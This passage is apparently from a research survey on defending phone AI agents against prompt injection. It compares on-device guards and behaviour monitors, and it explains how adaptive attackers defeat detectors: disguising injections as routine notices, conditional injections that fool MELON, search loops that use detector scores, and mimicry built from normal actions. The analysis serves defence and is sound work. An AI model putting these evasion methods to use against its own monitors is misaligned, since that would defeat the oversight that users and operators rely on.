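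Flagging only mismatched text that gives an instruction would avoid false alarms on most of these apps. It would still flag some accessibility labels, which may explain how to operate a control. Comparing the views would not catch the charger review, because its text is the same in all three.

### Running the check on the phone

A large model on a server can inspect screens more accurately than a small one on the phone, but the phone has to send it those screens, which can show payments, messages and medical records. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) measured how well a small model can do the checking locally. Their model, also called MobileGrail, examines each action an agent proposes, together with the current screen, and decides whether to block the action. They tested it on 210 runs that ended in a violation, such as an unauthorised payment, and 210 matching harmless runs. Because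 it judges actions as well as screens, its error rates aren't comparable with those of the image detectors above.

| Guard | Violations stopped | Harmless runs blocked | Median time per action | Memory on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a server | 95.5% | 7.6% | 5.11 s | – |
| Kimi-K2.6, on a server | 87.2% | 8.1% | 25.40 s | – |
| MobileGrail, best version | 76.2% | 15.7% | – | – |
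| MobileGrail, compressed for the phone | 71.4% | 14.3% | 4.70 s | 3.67 GiB |

The version that ran on a phone was slightly faster than Gemini but missed far more violations and blocked nearly twice as many harmless runs. It was timed on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end processor, and would probably be slower on cheaper phones. At 4.70 seconds per action, it would add about a minute and a half to a 20-action task. The model also needs 3.67 GiB of memory while the apps it is checking are open.

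A small memory budget also limits how much history the guard can use. MobileGrail receives at most three earlier screens, so it keeps a written record of what the user authorised and which instructions came from the screen. Removing this record from one version raised the share of harmless runs it blocked from 20.5% to 31.9%. An address that the user approved ten screens ago may look like an attacker's if the guard has no record of the approval.

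The privacy benefit of a local check depends on where the agent runs. If the agent's model runs on a company's server and already receives every screen, a second check on that server exposes little more. The case for a local check is stronger when the agent runs on the phone or when a different company would operate the server's detector. A phone maker could also use a small local model that sends a server only the screens it can't classify confidently. Fewer private screens would leave the phone, but the stronger model on the server would never receive an attack that the small model had confidently passed.

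## Can watching the agent's behaviour catch what content filters miss?

An agent that obeys the charger review has to open the address form, type a new address and save it, however mildly the review is worded. A behaviour monitor checks those actions instead of the text that prompted them. In principle, it can catch an injection in any wording or format, even one hidden in an image's pixels, as long as the injection changes what the agent does.

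### Scoring departures from normal

The simplest monitor learns what normal runs look like and flags any run that departs too far from them. Let *p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) be the probability, estimated from past normal runs, that the agent takes action *a*ₜ after the history *h*ₜ. One way to score a run of *T* actions is by its average surprise,

*S* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ),

with a flag whenever *S* exceeds a threshold.

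A monitor that averages how surprising each action is can miss a hijacked run with only one unusual step. In an invented example, a hijacked purchase takes 20 actions. Nineteen are routine, with a probability of 0.9 each, and the other, opening the address form, has a probability of 0.01. If each action's score is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, the routine actions score 0.105 each and opening the address form scores 4.605, so the average is 0.33. A harmless purchase by someone who shops in a slightly unusual way, where every action has a probability of 0.7, averages 0.36 and so looks more suspicious than the hijacked one. Scoring each run by its most surprising action would reverse the order, but the monitor would then also flag users who opened the address form because they had moved house.

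Developers can train a monitor on normal runs alone or on a labelled mixture of normal and hijacked runs. A monitor trained only on normal runs doesn't rely on examples of attacks, so it may flag new kinds of attack, but it will also flag harmless behaviour that is new. A monitor trained on labelled hijacks can learn which departures from normal behaviour matter, but like a content classifier, it may miss hijacks unlike its examples.

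### What counts as an anomaly?

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns only from normal runs. It reads a log of the agent's tool calls, works out which tools normally follow which, and splits the runs into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, one condition might be that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. A new run is anomalous if it contains an unfamiliar sequence of tools, or a familiar sequence whose content makes no sense, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. This definition covers malfunctions as well as attacks.

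The researchers tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, it caught 96% of the abnormal hospital runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 3% of the normal hospital runs and 7% of the normal purchasing runs. With a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, it flagged about 36% of the normal hospital runs.

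In a separate exercise at a technology company, testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs with an abnormal path. That agent works through five fixed stages, so a run with two stages swapped is easy to spot, but people use phones much less regularly.

The anomalies in *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are all mistakes by the agent, not attacks: failing the task, taking unnecessary steps, and carrying on when the task is finished or impossible. To produce labelled examples, the researchers inserted an error into one step of a successful run and had a language model continue from there. They then fine-tuned a small model on more than 60,000 normal and altered runs. This model had a precision of 82.9% and a recall (detection rate) of 82.5%, and it correctly located and described the error in 54% of cases.

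By this standard, a phone agent that scrolled up and down the same reviews would be anomalous, but one that quickly and competently changed the delivery address might not be. TrajAD's results are somewhat encouraging for unfamiliar tasks. When all tasks in which an agent acts in a physical environment were left out of training, the F1 score on those tasks was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% with them included. But the kinds of error stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that a monitor would recognise a new kind of hijack.

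### DriftNet

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a monitor specifically on injections, using data from the 12,536 synthetic runs they describe in *AgentDrift* (2026). Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the runs, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The agent obeys an injection in 5,536 runs and reads one but refuses it in 1,500. Another 4,000 runs are ordinary, and the last 1,500 are harmless look-alikes, in which legitimate content resembles an attack, such as a real security warning that the agent has to deal with. The researchers screened the collection with a language model, which the look-alikes fooled, and also checked 1,200 runs by hand.

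The hijacked runs follow three patterns. In a full hijack, every action after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent serves the attacker for one or two steps and then returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, the agent continues normally for a while before taking a single hostile action.

DriftNet reads a log in which each step lists the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the tool's input and the result. A ready-made text encoder turns each step into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe any email or web addresses the agent used, including whether they lie outside the user's known contacts and organisation. In one banking run, the agent looks up loan fees and receives a false policy with an instruction to send customer information to an outside address. All four numbers are zero at that step because the agent has only read the address. Three of them rise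 at the next step, when the agent adds the address as a payee.

A small transformer network, with fewer than two million weights, then compares every step with those before and after it. It estimates the probability that the run was hijacked and labels each step as harmless, hijacked, the entry point of an injection, or a resisted injection.

The researchers tested DriftNet on 1,722 runs built from task templates that were not in the training data. They compared it with a simpler baseline that uses only six totals or yes-or-no features per run, such as the number of steps, outside recipients and suspicious keywords.

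| Kind of run | Runs in the test | Flagged by the baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijack | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Harmless look-alike | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Resisted injection | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |

DriftNet's overall F1 score was 0.983, against 0.678 for the baseline. The baseline did well when a run contained many hostile actions, but one or two among ordinary actions barely changed its totals, much as a single odd action barely changed the average in the invented purchase. The 2.9% flag rate for look-alikes is based on only six flagged runs, so the true rate for similar runs could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

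A content classifier that recognised the hostile text would interrupt all 218 runs in which the agent resisted the injection. The result for these runs shows that a monitor can avoid such unnecessary interruptions. But DriftNet also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which makes the decision easy when the agent writes down its refusal. A monitor without access to that reasoning might do worse.

### Confident errors and a shortcut in the data

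DriftNet made 26 errors in the test, and most were far from the threshold. It assigned a probability below 0.12 to 11 of the 12 hijacks it missed, and a probability above 0.99 to 12 of its 14 false alarms. Moving the threshold would therefore have corrected few of the errors. An operator also couldn't use the scores to pick out doubtful cases for a person to check. Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise recalibrating the probabilities on separate data before relying on them.

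In 11 of the 12 missed hijacks, the hostile actions were internal, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder, and involved no outside address. In nine, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction. The researchers attribute these nine misses at least partly to faults in the synthetic data, which seems fair because the system reads text. The false alarms came mostly from coding and web browsing, where harmless runs also applied security patches or opened outside websites.

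Another reason to doubt the headline score is that runs with the same invented user tend to belong to the same category. Each user has a name, an employer and a list of contacts. The researchers found that guessing each user's most common label in training would classify 86.9% of the test runs correctly. Always guessing "not hijacked" would get 55.0%. DriftNet got 98.5% right, but its text encoder reads names and addresses, so some of that accuracy may come from recognising the users.

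The researchers point out that DriftNet can't use this shortcut to work out which step in a run is hostile, yet it located the entry point exactly in 98.7% of hijacked runs. This is good evidence that it learned more than the names. They recommend repeating the test with anonymised text and with invented users who don't appear in training. Even then, the runs would all be written by one model and have at most 11 steps, and no attacker would have tried to evade DriftNet.

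To work on phones, the method would need new data and a way to work out from the screen what each tap does. DriftNet's log names each tool, so adding a payee is always labelled as such. An agent that works from the screen may record only a tap at certain coordinates, which could mean "Save" in one app and "Pay" in another.

### A test on phones

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested monitoring on 204 Android runs, half safe and half unsafe, drawn from an environment with 50 apps and system components. Half of the safe runs were corrected versions of unsafe ones, which makes it harder to score well just by recognising the task. The monitor combines fixed rules, which check for changes to system files and for sensitive words or patterns on the screen, such as card numbers, with a language model that judges the screenshots and the agent's actions. It flags a run if either part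 does.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy and F1 instead of precision and recall, but the other figures follow because the set is balanced. If TP is the number of unsafe runs flagged and FP the number of safe runs flagged, then

TP − FP = 204 × accuracy − 102, and F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + 102).

Solving these for GPT-4o, with the monitor reading each run in consecutive chunks, gives the following results.

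| Monitor | Unsafe runs flagged (recall) | Safe runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 51 of 102 (50%) | 29 of 102 (28%) | 64% |
| OS-Sentinel with GPT-4o | 78 of 102 (76%) | 56 of 102 (55%) | 58% |

OS-Sentinel caught 27 more unsafe runs than GPT-4o alone but also wrongly flagged 27 more safe ones, so accuracy stayed at 60.8%. The F1 score rose from 56.0% to 66.1% because it doesn't count safe runs that were correctly passed. Sun and colleagues chose this balance because a false alarm only pauses the task, while a miss may cause permanent loss. Requiring both parts of OS-Sentinel to flag a run removed some false alarms, but with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge it lowered F1 from 70.2% to 52.8%, because the two parts seldom flag the same runs.

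In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to clear an app's cache to free up space. The rules detected a change to the file system and classified it as destructive, although the user had requested it. Rules triggered by sensitive words have a similar weakness on a phone, where account numbers and security codes appear in many ordinary tasks.

The test gives little evidence about injection itself, because only six of the 102 unsafe runs (5.9%) were in the prompt injection category, which the researchers define as hidden instructions in the user's own input. The unsafe runs more often involved an agent automating too much or exposing private data. The models are also dated. Gemini 3.8 Flash made far fewer errors of both kinds in the MobileGrail comparison. Those runs were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a newer judge would improve on OS-Sentinel's figures.

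### Unusual but harmless

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to pay a plumber for the first time. The payee is new, the amount may be larger than usual, and the account details came in a message, all of which would also be true of a fraud. On the user's first trip abroad, the agent might open an unfamiliar taxi app late at night and share the user's location with a stranger. An app update can make the agent's behaviour look unusual even when the user does nothing new. If a shop moves its address form from the account menu to the checkout, every purchase there immediately departs from the learned pattern.

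Network security researchers met this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why anomaly detection was so popular in research but so rare on working networks. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding meaningful novelties. Training only on normal activity assumes a closed world, in which the examples cover everything legitimate and whatever remains is an attack. Ordinary traffic on real networks varies too much for that assumption to hold. They also described a "semantic gap" between detecting abnormal activity and explaining what it means to the person who has to respond.

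Their argument is about how hard the task is, and it doesn't rule out monitors with a narrow purpose. They recommended limiting a detector's scope, and TraceAegis's success with a fixed five-stage workflow fits that advice. A monitor for one banking app's payment process would have a better chance of working than one for everything a person does with a phone. Language models can also help explain some unusual behaviour. For example, a model given the user's request to pay a plumber can use it to account for a new payee.

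Retraining on recent runs would help a monitor adjust to an app update, but any hijacked runs the monitor had missed would go into the new training data as examples of normal behaviour.

### Attacks made of normal actions

An attacker can also use only behaviour that the monitor accepts. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed how to do this against pH, a monitor of the requests a program makes to the operating system. During training, pH recorded every sequence of six consecutive requests. It then treated any sequence it had not recorded as suspicious.

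Let *A* be the set of all runs that the monitor accepts and *M* the set of all runs that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one run belongs to both sets. Wagner and Soto wrote a program to search for such a run. It had two ways to make an attack look normal. It could pad the attack with requests that have no effect, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, and nearly every type of request could serve as padding. It could also exploit the fact that pH ignored the details of each request, so that opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file.

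Wagner and Soto tried this on an existing attack against a file server. The search found no undetected version of the original, because three of its requests never occurred in normal use. They then dropped those three and had the attack add a new administrator account instead of opening a command line. The search found an undetected version of this attack, which surrounded eight essential requests with more than 120 harmless ones. They checked the sequence against the monitor's records and found no mismatches, but they didn't build the working attack.

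Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker had already taken over the program and could choose every request. An attacker who writes a product review has less control, because the review can only influence an agent that may ignore it. But the reviewer may not need to disguise anything, because an agent that obeys the review uses the shop's ordinary address form, as it would for any change of address. Many customers change their address before ordering, so the normal purchases used to train a monitor probably include the same taps in the same order.

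A monitor can shrink *A* by looking at more detail. If it compares the new address with those in the user's contacts, it will block the attacker's address but also flag a gift to a new colleague. Comparing the new address with the user's request is more precise, because any run that sends the charger somewhere the user didn't ask for then falls outside *A*, however normal the taps. This works only when the request makes clear where the charger should go. If the user had said "send it to the address in my messages", an attacker's message and a friend's could lead to identical actions, and the monitor, like a content classifier, would lack the evidence to tell them apart.

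### When does the warning arrive?

Wagner and Soto distinguished between an attacker breaking in and later doing harm. Monitors such as pH usually detect the harm, because breaking in may leave no trace in the program's requests. Similarly, an agent scrolls through a review containing an injection exactly as it scrolls through the others, so the monitor has nothing to detect until the agent begins to act on the injection.

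Several of these monitors can detect a problem only after the agent has acted. DriftNet works from a completed log, so it can't block anything. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on a growing log, where it could identify the injection after the first hijacked action. TrajAD is designed to check the run at fixed intervals and return the agent to the step before an error. That can restore an edited form, but it can't recall a message or a payment. OS-Sentinel's file check compares the system before and after a step, and the instructions for its step-by-step judge include the next screen, so both work only after the action has happened.

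OS-Sentinel also did poorly at finding when a run became unsafe. The scoring rule gives full marks for passing a safe run or naming the exact unsafe step, partial marks for being one or two steps out, and nothing for other errors. The best score for any monitor was 27.6 out of 100. If the average covers all 204 runs, as Sun and colleagues state, a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 50.

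To prevent harm, a monitor has to judge the agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. MobileGrail does this, as does MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's task to see whether it still proposes the same action. Such a monitor has several chances to stop the charger attack, because the agent has to open the form, type the address, save it and place the order, and only placing the order is hard to undo.

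A late warning can still be useful. If the monitor reports the changed address an hour after the order, the user may be able to correct it before the parcel leaves. Without the warning, the user might not notice the change, since the agent did buy a charger as requested. If a log identifies the hostile review, the user can also see which other actions to check. But if the injected instruction is to send a single message containing a door code, a warning is useful only if it comes before the agent taps "Send", when the agent has not yet done anything unusual.

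## How do adaptive attackers get past detectors?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from static attack sets, which are fixed lists of injections that nobody revised after seeing how the detector responded. If the charger review fails, an adaptive attacker rewrites it, tries again and builds on whichever version came closest to working.

### The search loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) breaks an adaptive attack into four steps. The attacker proposes several injections, scores each one's performance against the defended agent, selects the most promising, and uses them to write the next batch. The attacker repeats these steps until an injection works or the attempts run out.

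Their main automated attack relies mostly on language models. One model reads a selection of earlier attempts and the agent's responses, then writes eight new injections. Another rates each attempt from 1 to 10. Without the ratings, the attacker would have no way to tell failures apart, and the search would be close to random. For example, an agent that opened the address form and then stopped came closer to being hijacked than one that scrolled past the review, so the attacker can build on the first attempt.

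The attacker has to get past the detector and still move the agent. Let δ be the injection, *f*(δ) the detector's score and τ its threshold. The attack works only if

*f*(δ) ≤ τ and the agent obeys δ.

An injection has to get past the detector and still steer the agent, and these goals can conflict. A blunt command may steer the agent but score above the detector's threshold, while a hint vague enough to pass may have no effect. Biswas tested a very simple attacker that had a language model rewrite each injection four times and kept the version the detector scored lowest. Because a rewrite that lowers the score can also weaken the instruction, Biswas counted that version as a success only if a small language model still followed it.

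Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, put both aims into one quantity for an algorithm to minimise:

*L* = α*L*_attack + (1 − α)*L*_detect.

*L*_attack is low when the agent is likely to take the attacker's action, *L*_detect is low when the detector is likely to pass the text, and α sets the balance between them. If the agent and the detector split text into different units, the algorithm can't minimise the sum directly, so it alternates between the two terms. It used this alternating method against ProtectAI's detector, whose detection rate fell from 61% to 1% on one agent and 10% on another.

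Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on two small open-weight models, and the attack success rate exceeded 50% in every case. One defence, a filter for improbable text, caught 65% of the attack strings from a standard algorithm, which often produces gibberish. When the researchers switched to an algorithm that writes readable text, the filter caught about 1%.

### What the attacker can see

The loop's speed depends on what the attacker learns from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. The last column below gives plausible routes to each level on a phone. These routes are inferred from how the products work, and the studies did not measure them.

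| Access | What the attacker sees | What it allows | Possible route on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | The model's weights and internal calculations | Calculating which changes in wording would lower the score | Extracting a detector that runs on the device, or downloading it if it is public |
| Scores only | A number for each attempt | Telling a near miss from a hopeless attempt | A detector that its maker also offers as an online service |
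| Outcomes only | What the agent did | Keeping what worked and interpreting what didn't | A test account on the attacker's own phone |

A test account is the easiest kind of access for an attacker to get. The attacker could buy the same phone as the victims, list a cheap product in the shop, post a review of it that contains an injection, and ask Gemini to buy the product. Gemini's live view of the task would then show the attacker where the injection failed.

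A detector that runs on the phone has to store its weights there. Encryption can make them harder to extract, but the attacker has the device and plenty of time. If the agent's own model runs on a server, extracting the detector wouldn't expose that model. The attacker could still use the extracted copy to discard injections that the detector would flag, then try only the rest on a test account.

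### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. Three add or repeat instructions in the prompt, and three train the model to resist attacks. Four are detectors: ProtectAI's, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The remaining two, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and the other two address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules.

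The researchers used four kinds of attack. One uses a model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. Another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for injections that come closer to working. The third is the search described above, which runs language models in a loop, and the fourth uses human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods they expected to work best, so the results aren't a ranking of the twelve defences.

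They tested the detectors and MELON on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each. After every attempt against a detector, the search attack received the detector's score and verdict. The static column gives the success rate of AgentDojo's standard injection, and the medians cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Median attempts |
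|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test would have revealed no weakness in any setup in the table. The 81% attack success rate against ProtectAI can't be compared with the lower rate for no defence, because the researchers left out some scenarios for ProtectAI alone.

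PIGuard did better against attacks, but it also cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Prompt Guard had little effect on either ordinary tasks or attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their modest resistance if an operator tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

For the human attacks, the researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defence was in place. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario independently, while the search had a single run. Among the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded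 in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

In the competition's Prompt Guard challenge, individual submissions succeeded more often with the detector than without it on five of the six models. A detector can't make an agent more likely to follow an injected instruction, so the increase probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried, but nothing suggests that Prompt Guard hindered them. With MELON, by contrast, fewer submissions succeeded on five of six models, and on one the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Each of these challenges used only one scenario.

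### Why the winning injections look ordinary

Adaptive attackers search for injections that a detector scores as harmless. This search eliminates open attempts to override the user, which score high. Many of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues publish resemble notes from an organiser, company procedures or system notices. They often present the attacker's action as a step the agent must complete before it can finish the user's task.

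This framing avoids the phrases that classifiers learn to flag. It also gives the agent a reason to act, because an agent trying to finish a purchase will usually do whatever the purchase seems to require. Nasr and colleagues point out that a detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag many genuine notices.

More capable attacker models appear to be better at getting past detectors. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) compared several models as attackers in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The strongest, Gemini 4 Argon, was best at making the attacker's action look necessary for the user's task and at rewording an injection to avoid suspicion.

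Attackers can get past a detector by disguising an injection, without searching for better wording. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) attacked PromptArmor, a detector that asks a language model to find injections and then deletes them. They began with AgentDojo's standard injection. If that failed, they tried seven prewritten templates that pass the injection off as routine metadata, sometimes next to an obvious fake attack as a decoy. They let a language model revise the text, up to ten times, only after trying the templates.

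| Defence | Standard injection | Added by disguised templates | Added by adaptive revision | Total attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the templates, so a better static set of attacks would have exposed them. The Sanitizer, the researchers' own defence, uses a language model to rewrite each tool output, removing anything that looks like an injection. It failed less often, but more than half of its failures appeared only when the attacker could adapt.

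### DataSentinel's hidden key

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that tests a text by its effect on a language model instead of by its wording. The detector generates a random secret key and tells a separate model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. The text passes if the model returns the key; otherwise, the detector flags it as containing an instruction that diverted the model.

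The idea was promising because it didn't depend on particular phrases and the attacker couldn't know the key. But earlier versions had false-positive rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of algorithmically optimised injections. To reduce these errors, Liu and colleagues made the testing model easier to hijack, so that even a subtle injection would make it fail to repeat the key.

They trained it against a simulated adaptive attacker. In simplified form, leaving out the part that keeps false positives low, the problem is

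min_θ max_δ *J*(θ, δ),

where θ stands for the testing model's weights, and *J* is high when the injection δ both passes the test and takes over the application. Training alternates between improving the injections and adjusting the model to catch them. The finished detector had a false-positive rate near zero and missed at most 7% of the injections from any of nine existing attacks. It also did well against three adaptive attacks, provided that the attacker's task differed from the user's.

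Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack a detector that checks whether a secret key stays intact. In one example, the application's task was to judge the sentiment of a text, and the attacker wanted it to detect spam instead. An injection scored higher if it produced the attacker's answers and left the key intact. The early attempts failed outright, but a few later ones partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined these until its injections passed the detector's test in every case. The application then performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

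The published example of a successful injection redefines the model's task rather than telling the model to abandon it, so that following the user's instruction gives the attacker's answer. The testing model was only repeating a key and had no such task to redefine, which probably explains why it still returned the key. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged that their detector was weaker when the user's task and the attacker's coincide, and redefining the task brings an attack close to that case.

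These experiments involved sorting texts rather than operating apps, so the 80% figure doesn't carry over to phones, though the method of attack might. A false delivery notice also leaves the user's goal in place. The agent still buys the charger, and the notice changes only what the purchase seems to require.

### MELON's double run

MELON compares the actions an agent proposes in two runs. After a normal run, it gives the agent the same tool outputs again but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise them. Summarising doesn't require sending an email or changing an address, so if the agent proposes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as coming from those outputs and flags it.

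MELON misses injections that work only while the agent is carrying out the user's task. Rewording seemed unlikely to produce one, because any injection strong enough to direct the agent ought to direct it in both runs, and the static attack never succeeded against MELON with either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini. But the search attack found such injections by trial and error, without knowing how MELON worked, and succeeded in 76% of scenarios with a Llama model as the agent. When the researchers gave the attacker the details of MELON's design, it soon wrote conditional injections, which ask for the action during the user's task and for something harmless during a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

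DataSentinel and MELON both test a model's behavior and rely on it behaving the same way in use. An attacker can defeat either one with text that affects the model differently in the two settings. Keeping the test prompt secret helps only a little, given the 76% figure. An attacker who reviews a phone charger also knows roughly what the agent reading the review has been asked to do, and can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is making a purchase.

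### An older lesson

Adaptive attacks had already defeated detectors in image recognition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined ten methods for spotting images subtly altered to fool a classifier. It bypassed all ten by looking for alterations that fooled the classifier and the detector at once. Carlini later co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, and Wagner had co-written the 2002 paper on mimicry attacks, which applied similar reasoning to a monitor of computer programs.

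Liu and colleagues knew this history but argued that injections differ from altered images. An altered image makes a classifier answer the same question wrongly, whereas an injection usually sets a new task, which a detector can look for. The attack on DataSentinel weakened this distinction.

Simple algorithms are far better than people at finding changes to an image that fool a model. But methods that calculate the best change are still unreliable for text, because small changes to a sentence have large and unpredictable effects on a language model. Nasr and colleagues therefore preferred to use language models and people to search for attacks.

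Google found the same gap between static and adaptive tests in its own products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist them. When the researchers developed injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. Each injection had to work on conversations the attacker had never seen, just as an injection in a product review has to work on many shoppers' agents.

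In tests of three attacks against eight defences for Gemini 2.0, the adaptive version of the attack did at least as well as the static version in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defended system gave noisy feedback that misled the search for effective injections. An attacker can get round this by also trying injections developed on an undefended model.

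### Detectors tested adaptively in 2026

*BASIS* (2026) reports the best recent result for a detector. It reads a language model's attention, the internal weights that determine which words influence which. One probe estimates whether an injection is present, and a second estimates whether the model is about to follow it. Against static attacks, BASIS cut the success rate from 10.0% to 0.6%. The researchers then had attackers with full access target one probe or the other. BASIS blocked every attack in most of these settings but was weaker when attackers targeted the second probe. The test covered only one small model and one instruction template. The attacks used general-purpose algorithms to add a suffix to the injection, so attackers who search for plausible notices instead might do better.

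Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test on a commercial system with its external defences switched on. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it to developers. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, compared with 2 of 80 for an existing open-source attack. This rate is low, but GLM-5.3 had only 25 attempts per scenario and wasn't the strongest attacker available.

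Their main tests, which measured models without detectors, show how much the attacker's ability matters. Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked in teams, sharing notes and a ranking of the best injections. Their goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model may refuse less readily than theft. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and the full budget of 320 in 66%. A detector that passes an adaptive test now may still fail as attackers become more capable.

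Attackers can run the same kind of search on images, which matters for agents that read screenshots. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested visual injections against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which had a detector. Half of the successful injections against Gemini needed only one step, while the median against Claude was 17 steps.

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defense is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, tested its models with a published adaptive attack. In most configurations the attack never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not report this as robustness, because the search never got started.

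Some of the better results against adaptive attacks come from defences other than detectors. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had held static attacks to a very low success rate. Adaptive attacks raised that rate against all of them except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says Progent's developers reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10% on two small models.

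### What an evadable detector is still worth

Detectors are still useful because many attackers will copy an injection from the internet and never revise it. PIGuard cut the success rate of such an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

Detectors also make attackers work harder. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. But automated attempts take little compute. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) puts one attempt by its attacking program at 0.6 seconds of GPU time. The extra attempts therefore matter mostly when each one carries a delay or a risk for the attacker.

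Discovery is one such risk. Suppose an attacker tests injections on a live service, where each failed attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alert that someone investigates. If the chances are independent, the probability of 45 failures without an alert is

0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 10%.

Even this weak detector would probably expose the attacker before the 46th attempt, and the operator could then remove the review, suspend the account and add the injection to the training data. An attacker who works on an extracted copy of the detector raises no alerts until they use the finished injection. Keeping the detector on a server therefore gives a phone maker a chance to notice the repeated attempts, but it also means that the phone maker receives users' screens.

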